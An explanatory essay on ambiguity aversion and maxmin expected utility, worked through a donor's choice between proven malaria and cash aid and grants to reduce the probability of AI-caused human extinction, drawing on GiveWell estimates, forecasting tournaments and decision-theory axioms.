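# Ambiguity Aversion and Minimax Regret in Choosing Between AI Risk Reduction and Global Poverty Aid

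## The choice, and the difference between risk and ambiguity

Ambiguity aversion is a preference, other things equal, for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without trustworthy probabilities. It selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. Both ideas belong to decision theory, the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, when outcomes are uncertain. Economists and statisticians developed them in the 1950s and early 1960s for bets and statistical problems, but the ideas apply equally to charitable giving.

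Suppose a donor who wants to do as much good as possible is choosing between health aid in poor countries and reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, defined here as advanced artificial intelligence killing everyone alive. Researchers have tested a number of health aid programmes in randomized trials, which assign a treatment by lot and compare the people who receive it with those who don't, so the donor can pay for bednets with a fair idea of how many deaths the money will prevent. Money for reducing AI risk goes to work such as technical safety research or regulation, and it buys a small change in the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody has measured that probability, and informed people put it anywhere from well under 1% to well over 10%.

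### Expected utility

The standard rule for choices like this is to maximize expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The decision maker multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose that a clinic programme will save 300 lives if the government approves it and none otherwise, that the chance of approval is 60%, and that each life saved counts as one unit of utility. The programme's expected utility is then

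0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 0 = 180.

A sure way of saving 200 lives would beat it. At a 70% chance of approval the programme would score 210 and win.

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave the rule a formal justification. He set out seven postulates about preferences and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if they assigned one definite probability to every event and used those probabilities to maximize expected utility. He meant the postulates as maxims that a reasonable person would want to follow on reflection, and he did not claim that people always follow them.

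Someone can accept the 60% and still reject the score of 180. A cautious donor might care more about the case where the programme saves nobody, and so give the chance of success a weight of, say, 0.36 (the square of 0.6) instead of 0.6, which would lower the programme's score to 108. Giving worse outcomes more weight than their known probabilities is called risk avoidance. Ambiguity aversion concerns the case where the 60% is itself in doubt, and a person can have either attitude without the other.

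### Risk and ambiguity

Discussions of the distinction between risk and ambiguity usually start with the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. Knight argued that when a risk is measurable, we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, so an insurer can nearly eliminate the uncertainty by pooling them. When a situation is nearly unique, there is no group of similar cases to pool.

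Knight also sorted probability judgements by where they come from. The chance of throwing a six can be worked out from the symmetry of the die, without throwing it. The chance that a house burns down comes from counting fires among similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no such symmetry to reason from and too few similar cases to count, so he relies on an estimate. Knight thought the house and the factory differed only in degree, since no two houses are exactly alike and few decisions are wholly without precedent.

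On that scale, proven health aid is close to the house fires. Trials have counted deaths among people with and without the treatment, and the main doubt is whether the next district resembles those already studied. An AI catastrophe is further toward ambiguity than the factory. Other manufacturers have enlarged their works before, and one could look up their results, but there is no record of how other worlds fared after building advanced AI.

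Knight is difficult to cite in support of treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently in practice. When only a single case is at issue, he wrote, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". He gave the example of an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that it holds three red balls for every black one, while another knows only that it holds both colours. If the second man has to bet, Knight said, he must act as if the chances are equal. By this reasoning, a donor considering a one-off event such as an AI catastrophe should make a best guess at its probability and then decide as if that probability were known. Knight's view of single cases is hard to reconcile, however, with his remark elsewhere in the same book that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is.

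The British economist John Maynard Keynes was working on the same difficulty and published in the same year. He distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it, meaning the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes also used urns as an example. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportions, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the argument for one half has more weight for the urn with known contents. Keynes was not sure whether this difference in weight should affect people's decisions.

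Keynes later became more emphatic. His best-known line on the subject, "We simply do not know", dates from 1937, as SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, points out. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) was writing about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability.

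Economists now call Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty "Knightian uncertainty" or "ambiguity". "Ambiguity" is handier because it leaves "uncertainty" free as the general word. Under ambiguity, a person can list the possible outcomes but has no good basis for giving each one a single probability, whereas an ignorant person cannot even list the outcomes. Ambiguity comes in degrees. Someone who knows only that a probability lies between 1.9% and 2% is very nearly dealing with risk, while someone who knows only that it lies between 1% and 99% knows hardly anything about it. The donor's doubts about AI catastrophe fall somewhere between these two cases.

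### Ellsberg's urns and sets of priors

Forty years after Knight, Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategic analyst at the American research institute RAND, turned the distinction into an example that Savage's theory could not accommodate. He described two urns with 100 balls each. The known urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn contains red and black balls in an undisclosed ratio. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on and nothing otherwise.

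Most people Ellsberg asked preferred to bet on red from the known urn rather than the unknown one. They also preferred the known urn when black was the winning colour. Each choice seems reasonable alone, but no single probability fits both. Let q be the probability that such a person gives to drawing red from the unknown urn.

- Preferring the known urn for red implies that q is less than 1/2.
- The probability of black from the unknown urn is 1 − q. Preferring the known urn for black implies that 1 − q is less than 1/2, so that q is greater than 1/2.

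No number is both. Because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, the person's utility for money doesn't affect the comparison, so a dislike of gambling with money cannot explain the pattern. Nor can risk avoidance that comes from how someone weights probabilities, since the same two inequalities follow as long as a higher chance of winning gets a higher weight. The few people who preferred the unknown urn for both colours face the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

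Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. He called the behaviour deliberate and orderly, and suggested that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply, though they do not actually expect the worst. His evidence was informal. He put the bets as hypothetical questions to colleagues and to the economists and statisticians who came to his seminars, gave them time to think, and explained which postulates their answers broke. Some, but not all, changed their minds. Savage himself, whom Ellsberg tested in 1958, violated the postulates. Whether he and the others were being irrational is still disputed.

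If one probability is not enough, the obvious alternative is to use several. A prior is a complete assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world, and a set of priors contains all the assignments that a decision maker regards as compatible with the evidence. Philosophers also call it a credal set or a representor. The unknown urn could hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100, which gives 101 priors. Under each of them, a bet on red has a definite expected value, from $0 if no balls are red to $100 if all of them are. The same bet on the known urn is worth $50 under every prior. Someone who keeps the whole set does not average the 101 compositions with equal weights, which would give a probability of one half again, as it was for Knight's bettor.

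A set of priors contains more information than a list of ranges. A bet on red from the unknown urn is worth between $0 and $100, and so is a bet on black. Adding the two ranges gives $0 to $200, but a person who holds both tickets collects exactly $100 whatever the urn contains, because every prior that makes red unlikely makes black likely. For the same reason, the way to compare two options under ambiguity is to compare them prior by prior, and to look at their separate ranges only afterwards.

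### Two grants

The rest of the argument uses illustrative numbers within the range of serious opinion. They are round figures, to keep the arithmetic easy.

The donor has one million dollars and two ways to spend it. The aid grant pays for proven health aid and saves 200 lives, or one for every $5,000. The AI grant pays for work that makes an AI catastrophe slightly less likely. Write p for the baseline probability, the chance of catastrophe if the donor does not make the grant, and r for the relative reduction, the fraction of that chance that the grant removes. The grant lowers the probability from p to p × (1 − r), a drop of p × r. If L lives are at stake, the expected number of lives gained is

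L × p × r.

L is 8 billion, the number of people now alive. It deliberately excludes future generations. Counting them would raise L, and if L passed 200 billion, the AI grant would beat the aid grant even on the most pessimistic estimate of the AI grant's effect, leaving no conflict to study. The baseline p lies between 0.1% and 10%. The relative reduction r lies between one in a million and one in 100,000, which assumes that the AI grant can help only a little and cannot do harm.

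The least favourable combination gives 8 billion × 0.001 × 0.000001 = 8 lives. The most favourable gives 8 billion × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 8,000 lives. The two grants break even when 8 billion × p × r equals 200, or when p × r is 1 in 40 million. The table gives the expected lives for several combinations, and its last row gives the break-even value of p for each r.

| Baseline p | r = 1 in 1,000,000 | r = 1 in 300,000 | r = 1 in 100,000 |
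|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 27 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 133 | 400 |
| 1% | 80 | 267 | 800 |
| 10% | 800 | 2,667 | 8,000 |
| Break-even p | 2.5% | 0.75% | 0.25% |

These expected lives are averages over outcomes of very different sizes. With p at 1% and r at 1 in 300,000, the grant has a 1 in 30 million chance of saving 8 billion people, and otherwise it saves nobody. A donor who knew both numbers exactly might still hesitate because of the risk. The choice is also ambiguous because the donor does not know p and r.

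Expected utility would still give an answer if the donor could settle on a best guess for p and r, but small changes in either guess can reverse it. If r is 1 in 300,000, a donor who puts p at 1% expects the AI grant to save about 267 lives and chooses it, while a donor who puts p at 0.5% expects about 133 and chooses aid. No experiment could show which of them is right. The answer is just as sensitive to r, the relative reduction. With p at 1%, the donor chooses the AI grant if r is 1 in 300,000 but chooses aid if r is 1 in 450,000, because the grant is then expected to save only about 178 lives.

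The donor could spread belief evenly over the whole range, much as Knight's bettor does with his urn, but the result depends on what "evenly" means. If p and r are independent and every value of each within its limits gets equal weight, the AI grant is worth about 2,222 lives. If instead every doubling gets equal weight, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as the stretch from 5% to 10%, the AI grant is worth about 672. Both figures are well above the aid grant's 200. But if the donor thinks 10% is too high a ceiling for p and lowers it to 1%, the same two methods give about 242 and about 122, one above the aid grant and one below. So the donor would have to defend both the ceiling and the method of spreading, and the evidence doesn't determine either.

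The aid grant's value is also uncertain, but much less so than the AI grant's. If the aid grant saved 150 lives, or 250, the break-even value of p × r would move to about 1 in 53 million or 1 in 32 million. The most optimistic estimate of the AI grant's value, by contrast, is a thousand times the most pessimistic one. It therefore does little harm to treat the aid grant as saving 200 lives under every prior, just as Ellsberg's known urn is worth $50 under every prior.

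The donor could ignore the ambiguity if the whole range for the AI grant lay on one side of the aid grant's 200. Every prior would favour the AI grant if its range ran from 250 to 8,000, for example, and aid if it ran from 8 to 150. But the range runs from 8 to 8,000, so the AI grant may do a twenty-fifth as much good as the aid grant or forty times as much, depending on the prior. The donor therefore needs a rule for choosing between the grants when the priors disagree.

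## What is measured about aid and what is estimated about AI catastrophe

The aid grant's 200 lives are a rounded version of estimates by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that directs donors' money to the programmes it finds most cost-effective. GiveWell estimates in *Our Top Charities* (last updated September 2025) that the money it directed between 2022 and 2024 saved a life for about $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 through cash rewards to parents in northern Nigeria who have their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 through insecticide-treated bednets. At those prices a million dollars saves between about 180 and 290 lives. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). It expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths (*Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns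 in DRC in 2027-2029*, 2026), which is about $4,100 per death, or 243 deaths per million dollars.

### From the price of a net to the price of a life

Nobody observes a cost per life directly. GiveWell multiplies a chain of estimates, and in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) it works through the chain for a million dollars spent in Uganda:

- It costs $22.15 to get one more child under five to sleep under a net, so the money reaches about 45,000 children.
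- A net protects for about two years, which makes about 90,000 child-years of protection.
- Without nets, malaria would kill 0.64% of these children each year, counting deaths from other illnesses that malaria makes worse. That is about 580 deaths.
- Nets reduce those deaths by 51%, so the grant averts about 295 of them, at roughly $3,400 each.

GiveWell then deducts 32% because other funders might have paid for some of the nets anyway. That raises the cost to about $5,000, the figure in the running example.

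GiveWell's staff also judged how far off each input could plausibly be. The last column of the table shows what the grant would be worth, in multiples of giving the money directly to poor households, if one input were at either end of its range and the others stayed at their best guesses. The best guess for the grant is 15.5.

| Input (Uganda) | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Value of the grant |
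|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per additional child under a net | $22.15 | $19 to $30 | 18 to 11 |
| Years of protection per net | 2 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 12 to 18 |
| Yearly deaths from malaria without nets | 0.64% | 0.3% to 0.9% | 8 to 21 |
| Reduction in those deaths | 51% | 45% to 58% | 14 to 17 |
| Deduction for other funders | 32% | 14% to 58% | 20 to 10 |

The reduction in malaria deaths is the input that depends most directly on trials, but it affects the result least. The result is much more sensitive to how many children malaria kills and to what other funders would have done, and no trial of nets measures either of those. Records of causes of death are poor where malaria is common, so GiveWell takes the death rate from a statistical model and adds a guess about indirect deaths.

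The running example counts only lives, so it understates what the aid grant does. In the Uganda estimate, 32% of the benefit is higher income later in life for children who avoided malaria. GiveWell bases the income effect on two studies of historical eradication campaigns, and discounts their results by 70% because it doubts the studies' quality. Including the income gains at GiveWell's weights would raise the aid grant's value by almost half.

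GiveWell estimates the overall value of the DRC grant at about 16 times its benchmark, with a 25th percentile of 5.4 and a 75th percentile of 20.8. If lives saved scale in the same way, a million dollars would avert about 80 deaths at the 25th percentile and about 320 at the 75th, a factor of about four.

### What trials of nets and cash have measured

The trials behind the 51% are large and old. Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (2018), by Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, covers 23 randomized trials from 1987 to 2001, with more than 275,000 participants. (Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence.) Five of the trials, with 200,833 participants, compared child deaths in places with treated nets and places without nets. Deaths from all causes were 17% lower with nets (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%), which is 5.6 lives saved a year for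 every 1,000 children protected (3.6 to 7.6). Ordinary cases of falciparum malaria, the deadliest kind, fell by 45%.

For Uganda, GiveWell takes the 45% from the trials, adjusts it for mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide and other differences, and applies the result to its estimate of how many children malaria kills there now. The Ugandan inputs imply about 3.3 lives saved per 1,000 children for each year of protection, well below the trial average of 5.6.

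Resistance matters because it weakens the insecticide, though the netting still works as a barrier. The trials give only a rough estimate of how much protection the insecticide adds. Only two compared deaths under treated and untreated nets. Deaths were a third lower under the treated nets, but the confidence interval ran from a 64% reduction to a 23% increase. The reviewers did not think the evidence on resistance was strong enough to lower their confidence in nets as a whole.

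The effect of cash on child deaths was harder to measure, because trials of cash transfers had usually been too small to detect a change in something so rare. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) used a trial in western Kenya that was large enough. Between 2015 and 2017 the charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000, about three quarters of a household's yearly spending, to each of more than 10,500 poor households in three instalments over eight months. The researchers chose the treated villages at random from 653, with two thirds of villages treated in some areas and one third in others, which let them measure effects on neighbours. In an earlier paper on the same trial, Egger and colleagues (2022) had found that recipients were spending 13% more a year and a half later, that people who got no money also gained, and that prices barely rose.

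In 2023 the team returned and recorded over 100,000 births, along with the deaths that followed. Among recipient households with a birth during the payment period, 19.5 fewer infants per 1,000 died before their first birthday, a 48% reduction. A simpler statistical model gave 44%. The two estimates differed more for deaths before the age of five, with reductions of 45% and 31%. Infant deaths fell by 39.7 per 1,000 when payments were arriving in the month of birth. Payments made before the pregnancy had no detectable effect, and once payments stopped, infant deaths returned to the level of the comparison villages.

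This result calls for caution because it comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed and depends on families' memories of births and deaths. It covers only 6,347 births in eligible households during the payment period, so the number of deaths is small. The team also dropped a timing analysis that it had registered in advance. That analysis suggested that cash increased deaths at every stage of pregnancy, which contradicted the overall result, and the researchers attributed this to a known bias in the method.

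Cash still saves far fewer lives per dollar than nets. If every transfer went to a household with a birth at the right time, a million dollars would avert about 20 infant deaths at the average effect, or about 40 at the birth-month effect, before delivery costs. This estimate is crude because the measured effect includes the benefit of cash that neighbours received. Walker and colleagues calculate that well-timed cash is comparable to several maternal and child health programmes that the World Health Organization recommends, and the families also have the money.

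### What the trials leave open

A trial shows what a programme did where the researchers ran it. GiveWell (2017, updated April 2025) guesses that studies often involve unusually well-run programmes in unusually suitable places, and says its corrections for this are rough. In 2011, GiveWell also found errors in a standard reference work that had put its estimate for deworming off by a factor of about 100.

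Researchers can check whether an effect transfers to a new place by measuring it there. DRC distributes nets to its provinces at different times, so households on one side of a provincial border may have new nets while nearby households on the other side have old ones. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* compares such households using a national survey from 2023 and 2024. Malaria infections and child deaths were both lower after net campaigns, by about as much as GiveWell had predicted. This is encouraging, but the timing of the campaigns was not randomized, GiveWell was checking its own earlier grants, and the analysis has not yet been peer reviewed. *Net Benefits* (Lim, Fullman and colleagues, 2011) had already found lower child mortality where net ownership spread, using household surveys from many countries.

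Spillovers can make a trial understate or overstate the effect of aid. *The fabric of life* recounts that Hawley and colleagues, working in western Kenya, found that nets also protected people in neighbouring villages that had none. A trial that used such villages for comparison would understate what nets do. Spillovers have the opposite effect if a large donor causes others to withdraw. After the 2026 grant, GiveWell will be paying for roughly two thirds of DRC's net campaigns, and it lists the reaction of other funders first among its uncertainties.

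Deworming is the best-known case in which a trial's long-run meaning remains in dispute. Hamory and colleagues (2021) followed up Kenyan schoolchildren twenty years after a deworming trial and found that those who had received two or three extra years of treatment were spending 14% more as adults. But Cochrane's reviewers pooled many deworming trials and found no average improvement in growth, school performance or survival. If the Kenyan result is right and applies elsewhere, a very cheap pill has enormous benefits. GiveWell has said that deworming might have a huge impact or close to none, and it evaluated the programme on its expected value. Whether a donor can avoid ambiguity by choosing global health therefore depends on the programme.

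The cost of averting a death also changes with the amount of money available. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a more than fivefold increase in its support. Earlier in the year, GiveWell had already lowered the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant from 8 times its benchmark to 6, and Coefficient Giving expects additional dollars to do less than they used to. If a grant at 16 times the benchmark averts 243 deaths per million dollars, one at 6 times averts about 90, assuming the same mix of benefits. Someone whose donation frees up money for the least cost-effective project on the list should perhaps expect to save 90 lives per million dollars, not 200.

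These uncertainties are far smaller than the thousandfold range for the AI grant, but they mean that 200 is a central estimate for good health programmes and that half as many would not be very surprising.

### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are based on people's forecasts. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months making estimates and trying to persuade each other. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, which is close to the running example's catastrophe. It used "catastrophe" for a much milder event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

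The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For the milder catastrophe, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that a quarter of the AI experts put extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and the bottom quarter's estimates were too close to zero to read off the graph.

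The next table uses these numbers as values of p in the running example and shows how many lives the AI grant would be expected to save, compared with 200 for the aid grant.

| Forecast of extinction by 2100 | r = 1 in 1,000,000 | r = 1 in 300,000 | r = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median (0.38%) | 30 | 101 | 304 |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile (1%) | 80 | 267 | 800 |
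| AI experts, 25th percentile (0.25%) | 20 | 67 | 200 |
| AI experts, median (3%) | 240 | 800 | 2,400 |
| AI experts, 75th percentile (12%) | 960 | 3,200 | 9,600 |

With the superforecasters' median, the AI grant beats aid only if r is above about 1 in 150,000. With the AI experts' median, r only has to be above 1 in 1.2 million. So for most of the range of r that the example allows, the choice of grant depends on which group the donor believes.

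The figures somewhat overstate the case for the AI grant. The forecasts run to 2100, and many of the 8 billion people now alive would die of other causes before a catastrophe in the 2080s. A donor who counts only present people should therefore give less weight to late catastrophes. The figures also date from 2022, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

The two groups argued for months, and the organisers offered money for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind. In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. The AI experts know the technology, but in earlier research on forecasting, subject experts did worse than people trained to combine different kinds of information and guard against bias. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore lean towards the superforecasters if they had to pick. They also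 point out that both groups are self-selected. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. Both biases would push estimates up.

Surveys reach more people, but each person spends less time on the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., January 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10%. The change in wording doubled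 the median, even though loss of control is only one way the outcome could happen and so cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. Disempowerment also covers cases where people survive, so neither figure can be used directly as p in the example.

### The case against using these probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard numbers like these. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

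A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as with Knight's house fires. For car accidents, the choice of cases might change the estimate by 20% or so, which is tolerable. Choosing cases is harder for wars and treaties, but forecasters still manage. Possible comparisons for AI catastrophe include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

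Alternatively, a forecaster can reason from a reliable model. Among extinction risks, only asteroid impacts have one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how impact frequency falls with size. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would need to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No one has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

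That leaves judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". People might still accept such estimates from someone with a good track record, but a track record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of questions, and on those the difference in score is tiny.

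The forecaster's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, forecasters with and without the floor differ by about ε² per question on average. Random variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so telling the two apart takes about 1/ε⁴ questions, or 100 million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Someone could therefore overstate every tiny risk a hundredfold without anyone being able to tell from their record.

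Because results would take a long time to arrive, the tournament's organisers rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's estimates. This method has worked in other settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, but it assumes that people who try harder get closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to find, forecasters may converge on a number that is already well known.

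Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should adopt policies that make sense across the whole range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The aid grant meets that standard, but the AI grant, as the example defines it, does not, because its only benefit is making a catastrophe less likely.

Their conclusion is about governments, which owe citizens a justification for restricting what they do. They allow that forecasts may be useful to private decision makers. A donor is one, and doesn't have to convince every reasonable person. But the donor wants to do good, not just to feel justified in guessing, so the argument about reliability applies even if the argument about legitimacy does not.

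Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that one-off events can in principle be given probabilities, so they disagree about how bad the evidence is. But bad evidence doesn't favour low probabilities. One reader of their essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is odd for Narayanan and Kapoor to be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The same reader asked why policies should have to be good if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

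The argument about scoring is also weaker for some forecasts. By the same formula, it would take only about 10,000 questions to catch a forecaster who never went below 10%, which might be feasible for a whole community of forecasters. Track records could partly check whether forecasters habitually give high probabilities to things that hardly ever happen. They could not check the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%, so the example's floor of 0.1% for p is a matter of choice. Lowering it would cut the AI grant's smallest value from 8 lives to nearly nothing, although the grant already loses to aid at 0.1%.

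Narayanan and Kapoor also object that scoring rules encourage an unsure forecaster to report the mean of the probabilities they find plausible, which a few high values pull up, when the median might better describe what they believe. An expected-value calculation needs the mean, however, because expected lives saved rise in proportion to p. A one in ten chance that p is 10% therefore counts as much as certainty that p is 1%.

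Another response is to look for better ways of producing numbers. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) say they think the problem is worse than Knight's kind of uncertainty, because nobody has yet thought of many of the harms that AI might cause. They propose that some teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probabilities and losses. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner and wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues expect that repeating the process for AI would gradually uncover new dangers and show that some alarming stories are less serious than they sound.

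The underwriters' figures would still be judgements. The donor's difficulty also differs slightly from the one Carpenter and colleagues describe, because the outcome in the running example, everyone dying, is easy to name, but nobody can list the routes to it. This makes it hard to estimate p, and harder still to decide which work would reduce it.

### The relative reduction

Even if everyone agreed on p, the donor would need r to know what the AI grant would achieve. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that policy needs an estimate of what an intervention causes, which requires a picture of the world without it. This is simple for asteroids, since they arrive whatever people do. For climate change, one can ask what emissions would be if nobody had a reason to cut them. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable because customers want that, so it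 is hard to say what a world without safety work would look like.

For a single million-dollar grant, this has little effect on the estimate of p, because a forecast of extinction already allows for what everyone else will do, and one grant hardly changes it. It does make r harder to estimate, because part of what the grant pays for would have happened anyway, and the donor needs to know how much. GiveWell faces the same question about nets, and its range of answers for Uganda, 14% to 58%, is one of the widest in its estimate. But GiveWell can at least look at which campaigns went ahead without its money.

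Estimating the effect of a safety research grant the way GiveWell does for bed nets would require the chance that the research yields a method that works, that the developers of the dangerous system use it, and that nobody else would have found it in time, as well as the share of possible catastrophes it would prevent. GiveWell has prices, surveys and trials for most of the steps in its estimate, but there is no comparable record for any of these. A funder can count papers published or laws passed, but no one has observed how they affect the probability of extinction.

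*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, estimates that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a baseline probability of 0.1%, which they considered highly conservative, and estimated that the money would remove at least 1% of that risk. Scaled down in proportion, $1 million would reduce the probability by 1 in 100 million, which equals 80 expected lives among the 8 billion people now alive. On this estimate, the donor should choose aid if only present people count. Greaves and MacAskill's argument for AI safety relies on the far larger number of people who might live in the future.

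Estimating a million's effect as a thousandth of a billion's assumes that each million does equal good. If funders take the best projects first, the first million in a neglected field does much more than a thousandth of the good a billion would do, and another million in a well-funded field does less.

In the running example, the grant saves 80 lives, Greaves and MacAskill's figure, when p is at its lowest, 0.1%, and r is at its highest, 1 in 100,000. They are therefore cautious about the risk and, by the standards of the example, optimistic about what money can do. The word "conservative" is easier to defend for p, which can be compared with forecasts, than for r. If a billion dollars would prevent only 0.1% of catastrophes, rather than the 1% they assume, a million dollars saves 8 people at their baseline risk. If they are right about the 1% and the risk equals the AI experts' median estimate,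 it saves 2,400.

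## Maxmin expected utility and its relatives

The aid grant saves 200 lives under every prior in the donor's set, while the AI grant saves anywhere from 8 to 8,000. A cautious donor might rate each grant by the lowest figure in its range. The AI grant then scores 8 and the aid grant 200, so the donor gives to aid.

Decision theorists call this rule maxmin expected utility, because the donor maximizes a minimum. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave it the form that most later work starts from. (The working paper became a journal article in 1989.) The value of an option f is

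V(f) = the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over all P in C,

where C is the set of priors, u is the utility of an outcome, and E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the prior P. Someone who follows the rule works out expected utility once for every prior, keeps the lowest result for each option, and picks the option whose lowest result is highest.

The rule fits the choices most people make with Ellsberg's urns. When the set contains all 101 possible compositions of the unknown urn, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $0, against $50 for the known urn. A person who follows the rule can therefore prefer the known urn for bets on either colour without contradiction.

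### Where the rule comes from

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person chooses as if by the maxmin rule if and only if they satisfy five conditions, as Savage had done for expected utility with his own conditions. Three of the five are ordinary. The person can rank any two options consistently, does not reverse a ranking because of tiny changes in the odds, and never ranks an option below another if it is at least as good in every state. The other two concern mixtures.

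The classical independence axiom requires that if you are indifferent between two options, you stay indifferent after mixing each with a third in the same proportions. Suppose you are indifferent between a red ticket and a black ticket on the unknown urn, and you mix each one half and half with a black ticket. The black ticket is unchanged, and the red one becomes a ticket whose colour depends on a fair coin tossed after the draw. Whatever ball came out, this mixed ticket has an even chance of paying $100, so it is worth $50 under every prior. Independence requires you to be indifferent between the mixed ticket and the black one, but anyone who dislikes ambiguity will prefer the mixed ticket because its odds are known.

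Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weakened the axiom. Their version, certainty independence, applies only when the third option is constant, offering the same prospect in every state. They argued that people can picture a mixture with a constant option more easily and are less likely to reverse their preferences because of it. The remaining condition is a preference for hedging, meaning that if you are indifferent between two options, you find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Full independence rules out any gain from hedging.

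These conditions also determine when a donor should split a gift. The aid grant saves 200 lives under every prior, so it is a constant, and mixing it with the AI grant provides no hedge. If lives saved are proportional to the money given, giving half a million to each saves 104 lives in the worst case, compared with 200 for giving everything to aid.

Splitting a donation can help when the options have different worst priors. Suppose the donor thinks either technical research or regulation will matter but does not know which. Under one prior, a million dollars for research saves 8 lives in expectation and a million for regulation saves 600. Under the other prior, the figures are reversed. Each project alone saves 8 lives under its worse prior, but half a million for each saves 304 under both. A maxmin donor would choose aid over either project alone, but would choose the split over aid.

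### What the set of priors contains

Each prior in the set assigns probabilities to possible worlds, so a prior that puts the baseline probability of extinction at 0.1% still gives that much weight to the world in which everyone dies. The maxmin donor judges each option by its expected utility under the least favorable prior, rather than by its worst possible outcome.

The statistician Abraham Wald had earlier proposed the maximin rule, which in its simplest form uses no probabilities and rates an option by its outcome in the worst state. The clinic programme, which saves either 300 lives or none, scores 0 under Wald's rule, however likely approval is. Under maxmin expected utility, it scores 150 if the chance of approval is somewhere between 50% and 70%.

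The AI grant also scores 0 under Wald's rule, because in most worlds it saves nobody. A grant with a 99% chance of saving all 8 billion people would score 0 too, and lose to a programme that was sure to save one person. Wald thought his approach reasonable when an experimenter has no prior distribution over the unknown quantity. As Gilboa and Schmeidler point out, the two rules agree if the unknown "states" are themselves probability distributions, such as the compositions of an urn. (The comparison is with Wald's rule for losses, which differs from minimax regret.)

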